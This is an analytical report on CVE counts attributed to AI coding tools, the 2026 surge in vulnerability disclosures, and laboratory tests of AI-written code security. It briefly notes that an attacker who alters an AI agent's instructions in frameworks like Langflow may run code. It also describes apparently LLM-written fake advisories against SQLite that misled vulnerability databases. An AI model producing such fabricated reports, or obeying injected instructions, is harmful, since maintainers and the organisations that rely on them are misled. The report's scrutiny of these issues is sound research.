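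The number of advisories also jumped. The Register reports 43,849 on 20 March, so the Radar added almost 3,000 in four days, more than five times its previous daily average. SSLab probably added a source or caught up on a backlog, since it's unlikely that so many new flaws were disclosed in four days. Some of the four extra cases may have come from that.

CSA's note also wrongly attributes 27 of the 74 cases to Claude Code. That figure is for March alone. The Register divides March's 35 cases into 27 for Claude Code, 4 for Copilot, 2 for Devin and 1 each for Aether and Cursor. For the whole period, Intelligibberish's *AI Coding Tools Are Flooding Open Source With Security Holes* gives 49 for Claude Code, 15 for Copilot and 10 for six other tools. Intelligibberish is a minor website, but its figures add up to 74, cover eight tools as the dashboard does, and match Kapernikov's for Claude Code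 and Copilot.

| | Claude Code | Copilot | Other tools | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 22 | 11 | 6 | 39 |
| 1 to 20 March 2026 | 27 | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| Total | 49 | 15 | 10 | 74 |

The first row of this table is the total minus March. Claude Code's share of cases rose from 56% before March to 77% in March.

These counts don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous than Copilot. Zhao says that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", and a tool that never signed its commits would have a count of zero however bad its code was. Copilot's suggestions leave no trace, but it also has an agent that commits under its own name. Khosravani and Mockus found over 1.1 million commits from that agent by late 2025, more than from Claude Code, so missing signatures may not fully explain Copilot's lower count. However, Claude Code has grown very quickly since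 then, and the two tools can't be ranked fairly without up-to-date figures for both.

### Five to ten times more?

SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is a little too strong because a few of the 78 cases may be false positives. But the true number is almost certainly higher, since the Radar can miss a case in many ways and there are few ways for a false positive to pass the final check.

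Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. His example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories. He believes its developers wrote much of it with AI but removed most of the AI tools' signatures. The Radar could confirm only about 20 cases there.

If AI had caused all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, the multiple for that project would be 15 (300 divided by 20), above Zhao's range. His range fits if AI caused between 100 and 200 of them. That is plausible for a project of this kind, but it is a guess, because the missing signatures hide how much of OpenClaw's code came from AI.

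OpenClaw alone can't support an estimate for all the other projects. It supplies about 20 of the 74 cases, which leaves about 54 in other projects. If AI caused 200 of OpenClaw's flaws and the Radar missed nothing in other projects, the total would be about 254, or 3.4 times the count. Even if AI caused all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, the total would be about 354, less than five times the count. The total could reach 400 to 700 only if the Radar also missed many cases in projects that Zhao doesn't name.

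The count has probably missed some CVEs from AI tools. A team that uses only Copilot's suggestions leaves no signatures, so its undercount could be far larger than OpenClaw's. But Zhao chose OpenClaw because its signatures were gone, and a team that leaves Claude Code's settings alone will have a much smaller undercount. These differences could cancel out, or the true total could be 3 or 30 times the count.

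The "five to ten times" figure is a guess by someone who knows the data well. A better estimate would need perhaps twenty projects whose maintainers are willing to say how they used AI. Researchers could take a random sample of advisories from each, find the cause of each flaw by hand, and count how many the Radar had caught.

### Does the low share mean AI code is safer?

Both 78 out of 46,831 and 74 out of 43,849 come to 0.17%. If AI tools now write a good part of the world's code, such a low share looks very good for them.

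Zhao disagrees, saying the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality". He told The Register that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused so few vulnerabilities, he argues, its code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer than human-written code", which he doesn't find credible.

He is right that the count doesn't show that AI code is safe. But he rejects the other explanation because he finds it hard to believe, and the Radar can't be evidence against it if he has ruled it out in advance. His two percentages also measure very different things.

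The 0.17% is a share of all advisories, including those for which the Radar found no fix and so never looked for AI. The 78 cases are 0.7% of the 11,240 advisories with a fix. A comparison with Claude Code's 4% of commits should count only Claude Code's own cases, of which there were 49 on 20 March. If 24% of advisories had a fix then too, those 49 were 0.47% of about 10,500 advisories with a fix. Claude Code's share of commits is then eight to nine times its share of flaws, rather than the 24 times implied by the original figures.

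Missing signatures don't easily explain the rest. The count of Claude Code's commits on GitHub almost certainly relies on signatures too, so a commit without one is missing from both the 4% and the 0.47%. Missing signatures would affect the comparison only if faulty commits lost them more often than others, which may be true of OpenClaw. Copilot's invisible suggestions don't affect it, because neither figure includes them.

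The age of the code is a better explanation. Claude Code's 4% is its share of new commits in early 2026, but an advisory from that time may concern a line written in 2015. Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude Code commits from before March 2025, so older code can't have come from it. Risse and Böhme mention that vulnerabilities often date from early versions of a program. If the 4% is about right, Claude Code's average share of commits over the year must have been well below that, since it started from zero.

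If Claude Code's commits were exactly as risky as everyone else's, the number of cases to expect would be:

expected cases = advisories with a fix × share of flaws newer than Claude Code × Claude Code's average share of commits since its launch

Nobody has published the last two quantities, so the table tries several values, with 10,500 advisories throughout.

| Share of flaws newer than Claude Code | Expected cases if its average share was 1% | Expected cases if its average share was 2% |
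|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 11 | 21 |
| 25% | 26 | 53 |
| 50% | 53 | 105 |

The Radar recorded 49 CVEs traced to Claude Code. If only a tenth of the flaws were recent and Claude Code averaged 1% of commits, it caused more than four times as many vulnerabilities as its share of commits would predict. If half were recent and it averaged 2%, it caused less than half as many as predicted. Both scenarios are plausible, so the low count is not evidence that Claude Code writes safer code, and Zhao can't use it as evidence of blind spots either.

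SSLab could probably supply one of the missing numbers itself. The Radar traces fixes back to dated commits, so SSLab should be able to count how many of those commits were made after March 2025, with or without an AI signature.

The share of commits will be harder to determine. Zhao counts more than 15 million Claude Code commits, while Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 in a snapshot from April 2026. Their archive leaves out copies of projects and probably lags behind GitHub, but the gap is very large. It also matters which projects the commits belong to. Many public repositories are hobby projects with no users, and hardly anybody looks for or reports flaws in them. If people use Claude Code for such projects more than for widely used packages, it will have few CVEs per commit, however safe its code is.

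### Why the count rose

Georgia Tech's count of CVEs traced to AI tools rose from 6 in January to 35 in the first twenty days of March. It could have risen this way even if the quality of AI code stayed the same.

The most obvious cause is the growth in AI code. Khosravani and Mockus found that monthly commits with an AI agent's mark rose from 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 by mid-2025. Flaws take time to reach an advisory, so those in code from 2025 would begin to show up in early 2026.

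A larger share of AI code also has a signature now. Zhao says most developers used AI for autocomplete a year earlier and have since moved to agents that write whole projects. Many agents leave a signature, which autocomplete does not. A developer who switches from Copilot's suggestions to Claude Code can therefore appear in the Radar's count for the first time without using more AI. The jump in Claude Code's share of cases in March fits this explanation, but it would also fit Claude Code simply becoming more popular.

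People are also searching harder for vulnerabilities. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the organisation that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, lists growth in GitHub advisories among the causes of rising CVE numbers and adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention. OpenClaw shows how much attention to one project can raise a small count. Five of the ten recent cases on the dashboard are OpenClaw flaws, all in versions from February or March. If all of its roughly 20 cases came in those two months, OpenClaw accounted for about 40% of the 50 cases the Radar found in that time. The rise would still be large without OpenClaw, from 6 cases in January to about 30 in February and March together.

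Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because AI systems began finding large numbers of flaws soon after the Radar's latest figures. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that notable organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before April. Some of those flaws will be in AI-written code, so the Radar's total could rise just because flaws are being found sooner.

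The remaining possibility is that AI-written code has become worse, or that people check it less. Zhao suspects the latter, and describes developers "shipping code they've barely read". He may be right, but the Radar can't show this because it counts vulnerabilities and not the AI commits that turned out fine. To find out, researchers would have to match all the signed commits from one month with unsigned commits of similar size in the same projects, then check after a year or two how many in each group had led to an advisory. The unsigned group would also contain some AI code, which would make any difference look smaller than it is. Even so, comparing such groups from two different months would show whether the risk per commit was rising, which can't be determined from monthly totals.

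## Why CVE numbers doubled in 2026

Georgia Tech's count of CVEs traced to AI tools grew in a year when CVEs overall were also rising fast. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and the flaws they use, measured the overall growth in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The group saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year.

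*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, or one in every 431 disclosed, which implies about 61,000 disclosures. If both totals cover the same records, another 39,000 followed in eleven weeks, or roughly 15,000 a month. Microsoft contributed to the year's total with a July update covering 622 vulnerabilities (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*) and an October update covering more than 1,400 (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*).

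Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the number of CVEs. The first two forecasts below come from Gamblin (2026), *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. The third comes from Greig (2026), *Google*, a news story for The Record that also covers a September report by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

| Date | CVEs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecast in February | 43,757 for the year |
| Forecast in May | 65,632 for the year |
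| Forecast in September | 96,000 for the year |
| Actual total on 18 November | Over 100,000 |

Monthly CVE totals differ somewhat between databases. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg, 2026) reports that they reached 9,919 in mid-2026 in a series from the US National Vulnerability Database. Google's figures for July and August were both above 10,400.

Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022, before AI tools could have caused it. Only 24 of the 100 organisations that assign the most CVEs had measurably sped up in the 18 months before the analysis. Gamblin also mentions a campaign at GitHub to fill in missing records.

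AI can add to the CVE list in four ways:

- AI tools write faulty code, and somebody later finds the fault.
- AI systems find flaws in existing code, whoever wrote it.
- AI systems invent flaws that don't exist, and people report them.
- AI products have flaws of their own, like any other software.

CSA's note is about the faulty code that AI tools write, so a rise from any of the other causes has little bearing on its claim. But one CVE can have several of these causes. For example, OpenClaw is an AI product, and Georgia Tech traced its display-name flaw to a commit with an AI tool's signature. If an AI system also found that flaw, AI was involved in three ways.

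### Finding flaws that were already there

Vulnerability reports on GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people sending reports and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled. No single person sent more than about 3% of the reports, so a few enthusiasts with new tools can't explain the rise.

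According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub also received almost 4,000 requests for CVE identifiers in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier.

Throughout the surge, GitHub assigned a CVE identifier to 91% to 94% of requests, about the same rate as before or slightly higher. If most of the new requests had been junk, this rate should have fallen. The rate doesn't show that the private reports were equally good, though, because maintainers usually discard bad reports before anyone requests a CVE.

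Software companies saw similar jumps. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, compares disclosures up to mid-May with the same period in 2025. Disclosures rose by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache. Chrome had 378 CVEs by mid-May, compared with 194 in all of 2025.

Firefox is the clearest case because Mozilla gave a reason for the increase. Mozilla released 61 security fixes for the browser in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. It attributes the jump to its work with Anthropic and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Most of Firefox's code is older than AI coding assistants, so people probably introduced most of these flaws.

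Garrity only suspects that AI tools caused the increase for Chrome, and cautions that AI does not explain every increase. Companies may also have assigned more people to look for vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs published in July by 21 established software makers, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. They had published about 1,550 in June and never more than about 490 in a month before April, so July's total was at least 2,000 higher than January's. Google counted about 5,400 more CVEs of all kinds in July than in January, which means that serious flaws published by these 21 organisations made up more than a third of the increase. The organisations had little reason to publish false reports about their own products.

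A finding by an AI system still has to go through the usual steps before it becomes a CVE. A later VulnCheck report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), compares Anthropic's claim of 23,019 findings with the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck could trace to them. Many of the others may be duplicates or mistakes. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos, and only one turned out to be real. But if even a tenth of Anthropic's findings are real and new, they could still lead to more than 2,000 CVEs.

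### Flaws that do not exist

In late July 2026, somebody used a new GitHub account to publish 55 security advisories. Many concerned SQLite, a free database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. The security company JFrog investigated, and *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that 54 of the advisories were complete fabrications and one described a real bug.

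JFrog examined six of the SQLite advisories. It downloaded the SQLite versions they named, compared the claims with the code, and ran the sample attacks with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory placed its flaw at lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file in question had not changed since the previous version.

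JFrog believes a language model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, but the advisories also refer to functions that don't exist, which is a familiar error of language models.

The National Vulnerability Database nevertheless rated three of the six as critical. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave one of them the maximum score of 10 and lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. A company that automatically prioritizes critical flaws would have assigned engineers to fix these, although there was nothing to fix.

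Such reports can receive CVE identifiers because MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme and assigned these ones, doesn't require proof. Coopersmith (2026) writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most others that assign CVEs for someone else's code work "on the honor system". Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted the project. According to Coopersmith, MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

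This batch had almost no effect on the total. Even if all 54 fabrications had become CVEs in July, they would have made up about 0.5% of that month's disclosures. Nobody knows how many other fabrications have gone unnoticed, but they can't easily explain the rise at companies that publish CVEs for their own products.

They do waste a lot of maintainers' time. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment by the maintainer of Little CMS, a free program for managing colours. The maintainer added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" above some code that looked dangerous but was safe. Within days, people were sending "high importance vulnerability" reports about it. According to the meeting notes in CVE Program (2026), participants at a July forum complained about the same kind of false report, as well as duplicates and reports too long to assess easily.

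A fictional CVE is unlikely to inflate Georgia Tech's count, because a flaw that doesn't exist normally has no fix to trace.

### Flaws in AI products

Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. More than 1,500 of them were disclosed in 2026, about 2.5% of the roughly 61,000 disclosures that year up to August.

*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 782 of the 2026 cases, around half, were in frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise, which are used to build AI agents and connect them to other programs. These frameworks often let users give an agent a step that runs code, so an attacker who can change the agent's instructions may be able to run code too. Another 212 cases were in software that runs AI models and handles requests to them, such as Ollama and vLLM.

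The flaws in Amazon Q and Cursor that CSA's note on AI-generated code gives as examples also belong here. Amazon Q is Amazon's AI assistant for developers, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant. A flaw in Cursor can put a developer's computer at risk even if all the code Cursor writes is safe, and Cursor could still suggest the furniture company's faulty search page even if it had no flaws of its own. The two examples are good reasons to update the tools, but they are not evidence about the code the tools write.

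Attackers have started to exploit flaws of this kind. VulnCheck lists 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products for the first half of 2026, while Google had confirmed only a handful. The two companies probably define AI products differently, and they certainly have different sources of data on exploitation. In some attacks through Langflow, VulnCheck saw intruders steal login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and install cryptocurrency miners.

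### How much of the rise could AI-written code explain?

Monthly CVEs rose by about 5,700 between January and August. Georgia Tech's Radar counted 35 CVEs from AI-generated code in March. Zhao's highest estimate, which allows for cases the Radar misses, is ten times that count, or 350, which is about 6% of the rise. At the full-month pace of about 54 cases, ten times the count would still be only 9% of the rise.

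This comparison shows only rough scale, because the months and databases differ. Georgia Tech covers only open-source software, while AI tools also write code for Microsoft's closed products. AI-written flaws may also have become much more common since March. But to explain even half of the rise, they would have to number about 2,850 a month, or 81 times Georgia Tech's March count. It is much more likely that most of the extra CVEs came from better searching.

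Nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to each cause. Google warns that CVE records have no standard way to show that AI helped find a flaw. Researchers therefore rely on finders to disclose it, and someone who used Claude may not. Google adds that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, so public data undercount these discoveries.

A standard label for vulnerabilities found by AI would help a lot, but it wouldn't show who wrote the code. That would need a separate field, which maintainers often wouldn't know how to fill in.

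### Why better searching also finds more AI-written flaws

The Vibe Security Radar starts from published advisories, so its total goes up when people search harder.

Suppose that open-source packages contain 100,000 undiscovered flaws, of which AI tools wrote 1,000 and people wrote the rest. In an ordinary month, researchers find and report 1% of them:

1,000 × 1% = 10 AI-written flaws, and 99,000 × 1% = 990 human-written flaws

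Then better search tools arrive, and researchers find 2% a month:

1,000 × 2% = 20 AI-written flaws, and 99,000 × 2% = 1,980 human-written flaws

The number of AI-written flaws on the CVE list has doubled, although AI tools have written no additional code. These flaws still make up 1% of the list, so their share is a better guide than their count. The share is imperfect too, because researchers don't search all code equally. It will fall if they spend the summer on Firefox and other old programs, and rise if they all turn to OpenClaw.

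Better searching also finds flaws sooner. A mistake that Claude Code made in 2025 might once have gone unnoticed until 2030, but an AI system may now find it within months. The 2026 count then includes flaws that would otherwise have been counted in later years. Once the backlog of older flaws is gone, the count could fall even if new AI-written code is no safer than before.

### How many of these flaws do attackers use?

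Google found that half of the vulnerabilities it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, which is usually among the worst outcomes. The share was 26% for other vulnerabilities. Google also gave each flaw its own risk rating:

| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
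| Remainder, rated higher | 3% | 3% |

Vulnerabilities found by AI were more serious on average, but no more likely to be in the most serious group. Google attributes much of the difference to the people who run the AI agents, who choose to examine important infrastructure and code that controls access. An AI system that searched ordinary code might find less serious flaws.

An AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Google treats the confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

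VulnCheck collected 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compares this with the overall exploitation rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026 and concludes that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The comparison isn't quite fair. VulnCheck got 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. But many of those 495 flaws had been public for months or years. Only about 200 CVEs, or roughly 0.6% of 35,000, became known as exploited within 31 days of publication. If most of the AI-discovered flaws were also recent, attackers may have exploited them more often than other flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, though, the difference could be chance, and some of the 14 may have been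 public for longer than a month.

VulnCheck's overall rate is also about six times Google's 0.23%. VulnCheck gathers reports from many outside organisations, and a third of its exploited flaws are in website management software, especially WordPress add-ons. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck counted 495 in six, so the two companies clearly count different things.

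VulnCheck and Google agree that exploitation is rising. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew by 10% from the previous half-year, while CVEs grew by 45%. Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to about 18 in 2026. But according to Cyber Daily, the security company Rapid7 found that confirmed exploitation fell slightly, to 40 CVEs, while high-severity disclosures doubled in a year from 4,268 to 8,539.

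Attackers may not have had time to exploit many of the new CVEs. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, so many of the summer's CVEs had barely reached that age when Google published its figures. Google suspects that attackers increasingly use AI to study patches and learn how to exploit the flaws being fixed. Such exploits work only against organisations that haven't yet installed the patch.

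## Laboratory tests of AI-written code

Counts of CVEs and scanner alerts usually leave some doubt about who wrote the faulty code. Laboratory tests remove that doubt because researchers give an AI model a programming task and check the code it writes. The 45% figure in CSA's note comes from such a test, which Veracode has repeated several times since July 2025.

### A function with a gap in it

Each of Veracode's tasks is a single function with some code missing. A comment describes what the missing code should do, and the model has to write it. One of the Python tasks, printed in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), opens a database and asks for all the details of the user with a certain ID. An unsafe answer pastes the ID into the command:

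`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")`

A safe answer sends the ID separately:

`cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))`

Both lines find the right user when somebody types an ordinary ID, and the task doesn't require the safe one. The unsafe line has the same flaw as the furniture company's search page.

There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) and four types of flaw:

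- SQL injection, as in the example.
- Weak cryptography, which means protecting data with a method that attackers know how to break.
- Cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays text from one visitor in a way that makes other visitors' browsers run it as code. Someone could hide a script in a sofa review and take over the account of anyone who reads it.
- Log injection, in which text from outside goes into a program's activity log unfiltered. An attacker who adds a line break can forge an entry.

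Veracode's static analysis tool then checks each answer for the flaw the task was designed around. The security pass rate is the share of answers without that flaw. Veracode leaves out answers that don't compile, which are now very rare.

Veracode says it gave the models no security instructions because programmers mostly think about what the code should do and don't always notice when a request has security implications. It left out surrounding code because a model might copy that code's style. Its stated reasons for choosing the four flaws are that they are common and serious, that each task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, and that its scanner detects them accurately enough that nobody needs to check the answers by hand.

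These are sensible reasons, but the results then depend entirely on the scanner, and Veracode gives no error rate for it. The company says the scanner isn't "path sensitive", meaning that it doesn't track which way a program goes at each branch. It could therefore flag a function that stops if an ID contains anything except digits and otherwise pastes the ID into the command, even though that code is safe.

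Veracode also doesn't test whether the code works, so a model could pass the example task by leaving out the database query. Veracode checked a small number of answers by hand and found that this almost never happened.

### Did security stall?

In the first edition, models failed 45% of all tasks, 72% of Java tasks and 86% of cross-site scripting tasks. Veracode suspects that models do badly in Java because much of the Java code they learn from was written before SQL injection was widely known.

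Later editions tested newer models. The average for October 2025 in this table comes from adding up the 20 scores that Veracode listed.

| Edition | Models | Average pass rate | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 100 | 55% | Not listed |
| October 2025 | 20 | 57% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

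The best score in Veracode's October 2026 results was 73%, and GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% a year earlier. Yet Veracode (2026) presented the results as the first meaningful gain since the series began, with a record that beat the previous high of 68%. The company knew about the earlier score. *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), its infographic about the July results, reports that the best score had fallen from 72%. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so both scores could even be 58 out of 80, rounded differently.

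Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise in the average may come from which models it picked.

The security scores of Anthropic's main models rose between 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 4 scored 50% in 2025 and Opus 4.1 scored 49%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports 62% for Opus 4.8 in July 2026. Opus 5.5 reached 73% in October. OpenAI's models started higher and changed little, with 70% for GPT-5, 68% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-6-Sol. Veracode's July announcement that security had "stalled" fairly described OpenAI's best models but not Anthropic's.

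Small differences between models' scores, such as the gap between 68% and 62%, may be due to chance. If the 80 tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The rise from 50% to 73% is too large to be due to chance.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, averaged 56% in July, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) suggests that the extra reasoning works like an internal code review. The gap was much wider within the GPT-5 family, where GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 52%. OpenAI may also have trained its reasoning models on security problems, so the reasoning itself might not explain the whole gap.

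Other differences between models mattered less. In July, models built for programming averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Large models were only two points ahead of small ones, though by October the gap had grown to four.

### Where the failures come from

Models do well on two of the four flaws and terribly on the others.

| Pass rate | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
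| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

In the July 2026 figures, cross-site scripting and log injection caused 85% of all failures. Veracode explains that these tasks are much harder because the right code depends on where the data came from. Sending the ID to a database separately is right wherever the ID came from, but a program shouldn't clean every piece of text it puts on a page, because some of that text is formatting that the program itself produced. A programmer has to know whether the text came from a visitor. The tasks show only one function, so, as Veracode acknowledges, "the models have no way of determining this information".

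A model that solves every SQL and cryptography task but never cleans any text will score exactly 50%. Six of the eleven models in July scored between 50% and 53%. The finding that AI fails about half the time therefore largely reflects the test's design, since half the tasks leave out something the model needs.

The tasks are partly fair, because a careful programmer who couldn't tell where some text came from would probably sanitize it, and many web frameworks do this automatically. But an assistant in a real project can usually open the other files to find the text's source.

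Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It attributes these failures to a basic limit of today's language models, which it says can't reliably follow data through a program. This is hard to believe after Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find so many flaws in Firefox, which has millions of lines of code. Models can evidently trace data a long way when asked to look for flaws, but Veracode's test measures what they do without that request.

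### Averages that don't add up

Vonk noticed that the October 2026 figures are inconsistent. The 18 scores average 62%, but the four flaw types average 50.4% and the four languages average 52.9%. If Veracode still uses 20 tasks for each flaw type, these averages should all be the same.

Rounding can't explain the discrepancy. A model that passed every SQL and cryptography task, but only 18% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12.6% of the log injection tasks, would score 57.7% overall. The average score was higher, so the figures by flaw type can't come from the same 18 models.

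The likeliest explanation is that they cover every model Veracode has ever tested, while the headline covers only the new ones. That would also explain why they barely move from one edition to the next. By spring 2026 Veracode had tested over 150 models, and it added 11 in July. If about 161 earlier models averaged 15% on cross-site scripting, the 18 new ones would need about 45% to raise the overall figure to 18%:

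(161 × 15% + 18 × 45%) ÷ 179 = 18%

The same calculation gives the new models about 90% on SQL injection, 91% on cryptography and 18% on log injection. The four figures average 61%, close to the published 62%.

The calculation is rough, because rounding alone could put the cross-site scripting result anywhere between 35% and 54%. It also doesn't explain the first edition, in which the flaw types averaged 48% and the headline figure was 55%, so there may also be another cause. But if the calculation is roughly right, the newest models are much better at avoiding cross-site scripting than they appear in Veracode's table, and still very bad at avoiding log injection.

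### What a failure rate per task means

Veracode chose tasks where one of the four flaws could occur. Most code doesn't carry that risk, so the share of all code with these flaws is much lower than the test's failure rate. Suppose the furniture company has an AI assistant write a new ordering system with 1,000 functions, 20 of which could contain one of the four flaws. At October's average failure rate of 38%, about eight functions would be faulty, or 0.8% of the total. Eight vulnerabilities in one system would still be a serious problem, and there could be others that the test doesn't cover, such as missing login checks.

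The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In July 2026, models would have failed 15% of the time if the test had included only SQL injection and cryptography tasks, and about 87% of the time if it had included only cross-site scripting and log injection.

Agreement between tests with different tasks therefore proves little. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) treats it as significant that several studies found flaws in 40% to 45% of AI-written code. One of them is an early test of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues at New York University. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), about 40% of Copilot's answers in that test were vulnerable, but the researchers had picked situations where security mattered. With other situations, they could easily have got 20% or 60%.

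Veracode's test also can't show whether AI writes worse code than people do, because people weren't given the same tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) nevertheless credits Veracode's 2025 report with finding 2.74 times more vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in human-written code, though the report contains no such figure. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives a similar figure from unnamed secondary analyses. *Beyond Pass@k* also describes the 45% as a share of solutions that had passed all functional tests, although Veracode didn't run any.

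Veracode recommends its own scanners and repair tool in its announcements. Vonk reports that in October Veracode also argued that a mid-priced model with its scanner is safer than a top model without one. That may be true, but Veracode has a commercial interest in saying so. This interest shows more in the wording of its announcements than in its method, which it describes quite openly, including the weak points.

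### Tests that check whether the code works

Some newer tests check whether code works as well as whether it is secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was about. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but says it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

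*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six coding agents, which can open files, run programs and revise their work. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities and range from filling in one function to rebuilding a whole directory of code. The researchers judged the results with functional and security tests that the agents couldn't see. Most of the code worked, but the best model wrote working, secure code in only 25% of the tasks.

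These results are worse than Veracode's, but the tests are much harder. An answer has to pass two sets of tests, and the tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* cover 24 types of flaw. The tasks also come from code in which the original developers, presumably people in most cases, had made a mistake. Those developers would have scored zero on these tasks, so a score of 25% doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people.

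*DualGauge* (2025) found no reliable benefit from using agents, which can test and fix their code, over models that answer in one go when the agents had only a written specification to work from. It compared two agents, Codex and OpenHands, both running on GPT-5.4. OpenHands revised its code in 15% of the Python problems, and in those cases it fell further behind Codex, by up to six points on both correctness and security. The agents wrote their own tests and stopped once the code passed them, and an agent probably won't write a test for an attack it hasn't thought of.

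### Feedback and instructions

An agent can do better when something outside its own tests exposes a flaw in its code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, a system that attacks an agent's code before accepting it. If an attack works, FALCON sends the agent the details, and the agent tries again, up to five times per task.

The researchers used 186 Python tasks covering 77 types of flaw. The OpenCode agent, running on GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of the tasks but the security tests on only 28%. FALCON improved the security results for every combination of model and agent that the researchers reported, and the code mostly kept working.

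FALCON attacked the code with the same model that the agent had used to write it, so the model could find flaws in its own code. This suggests that many of the flaws arise because the model doesn't look for them, rather than because it lacks the knowledge to avoid them. The contrast between Veracode's scores and the discoveries in Firefox fits this explanation.

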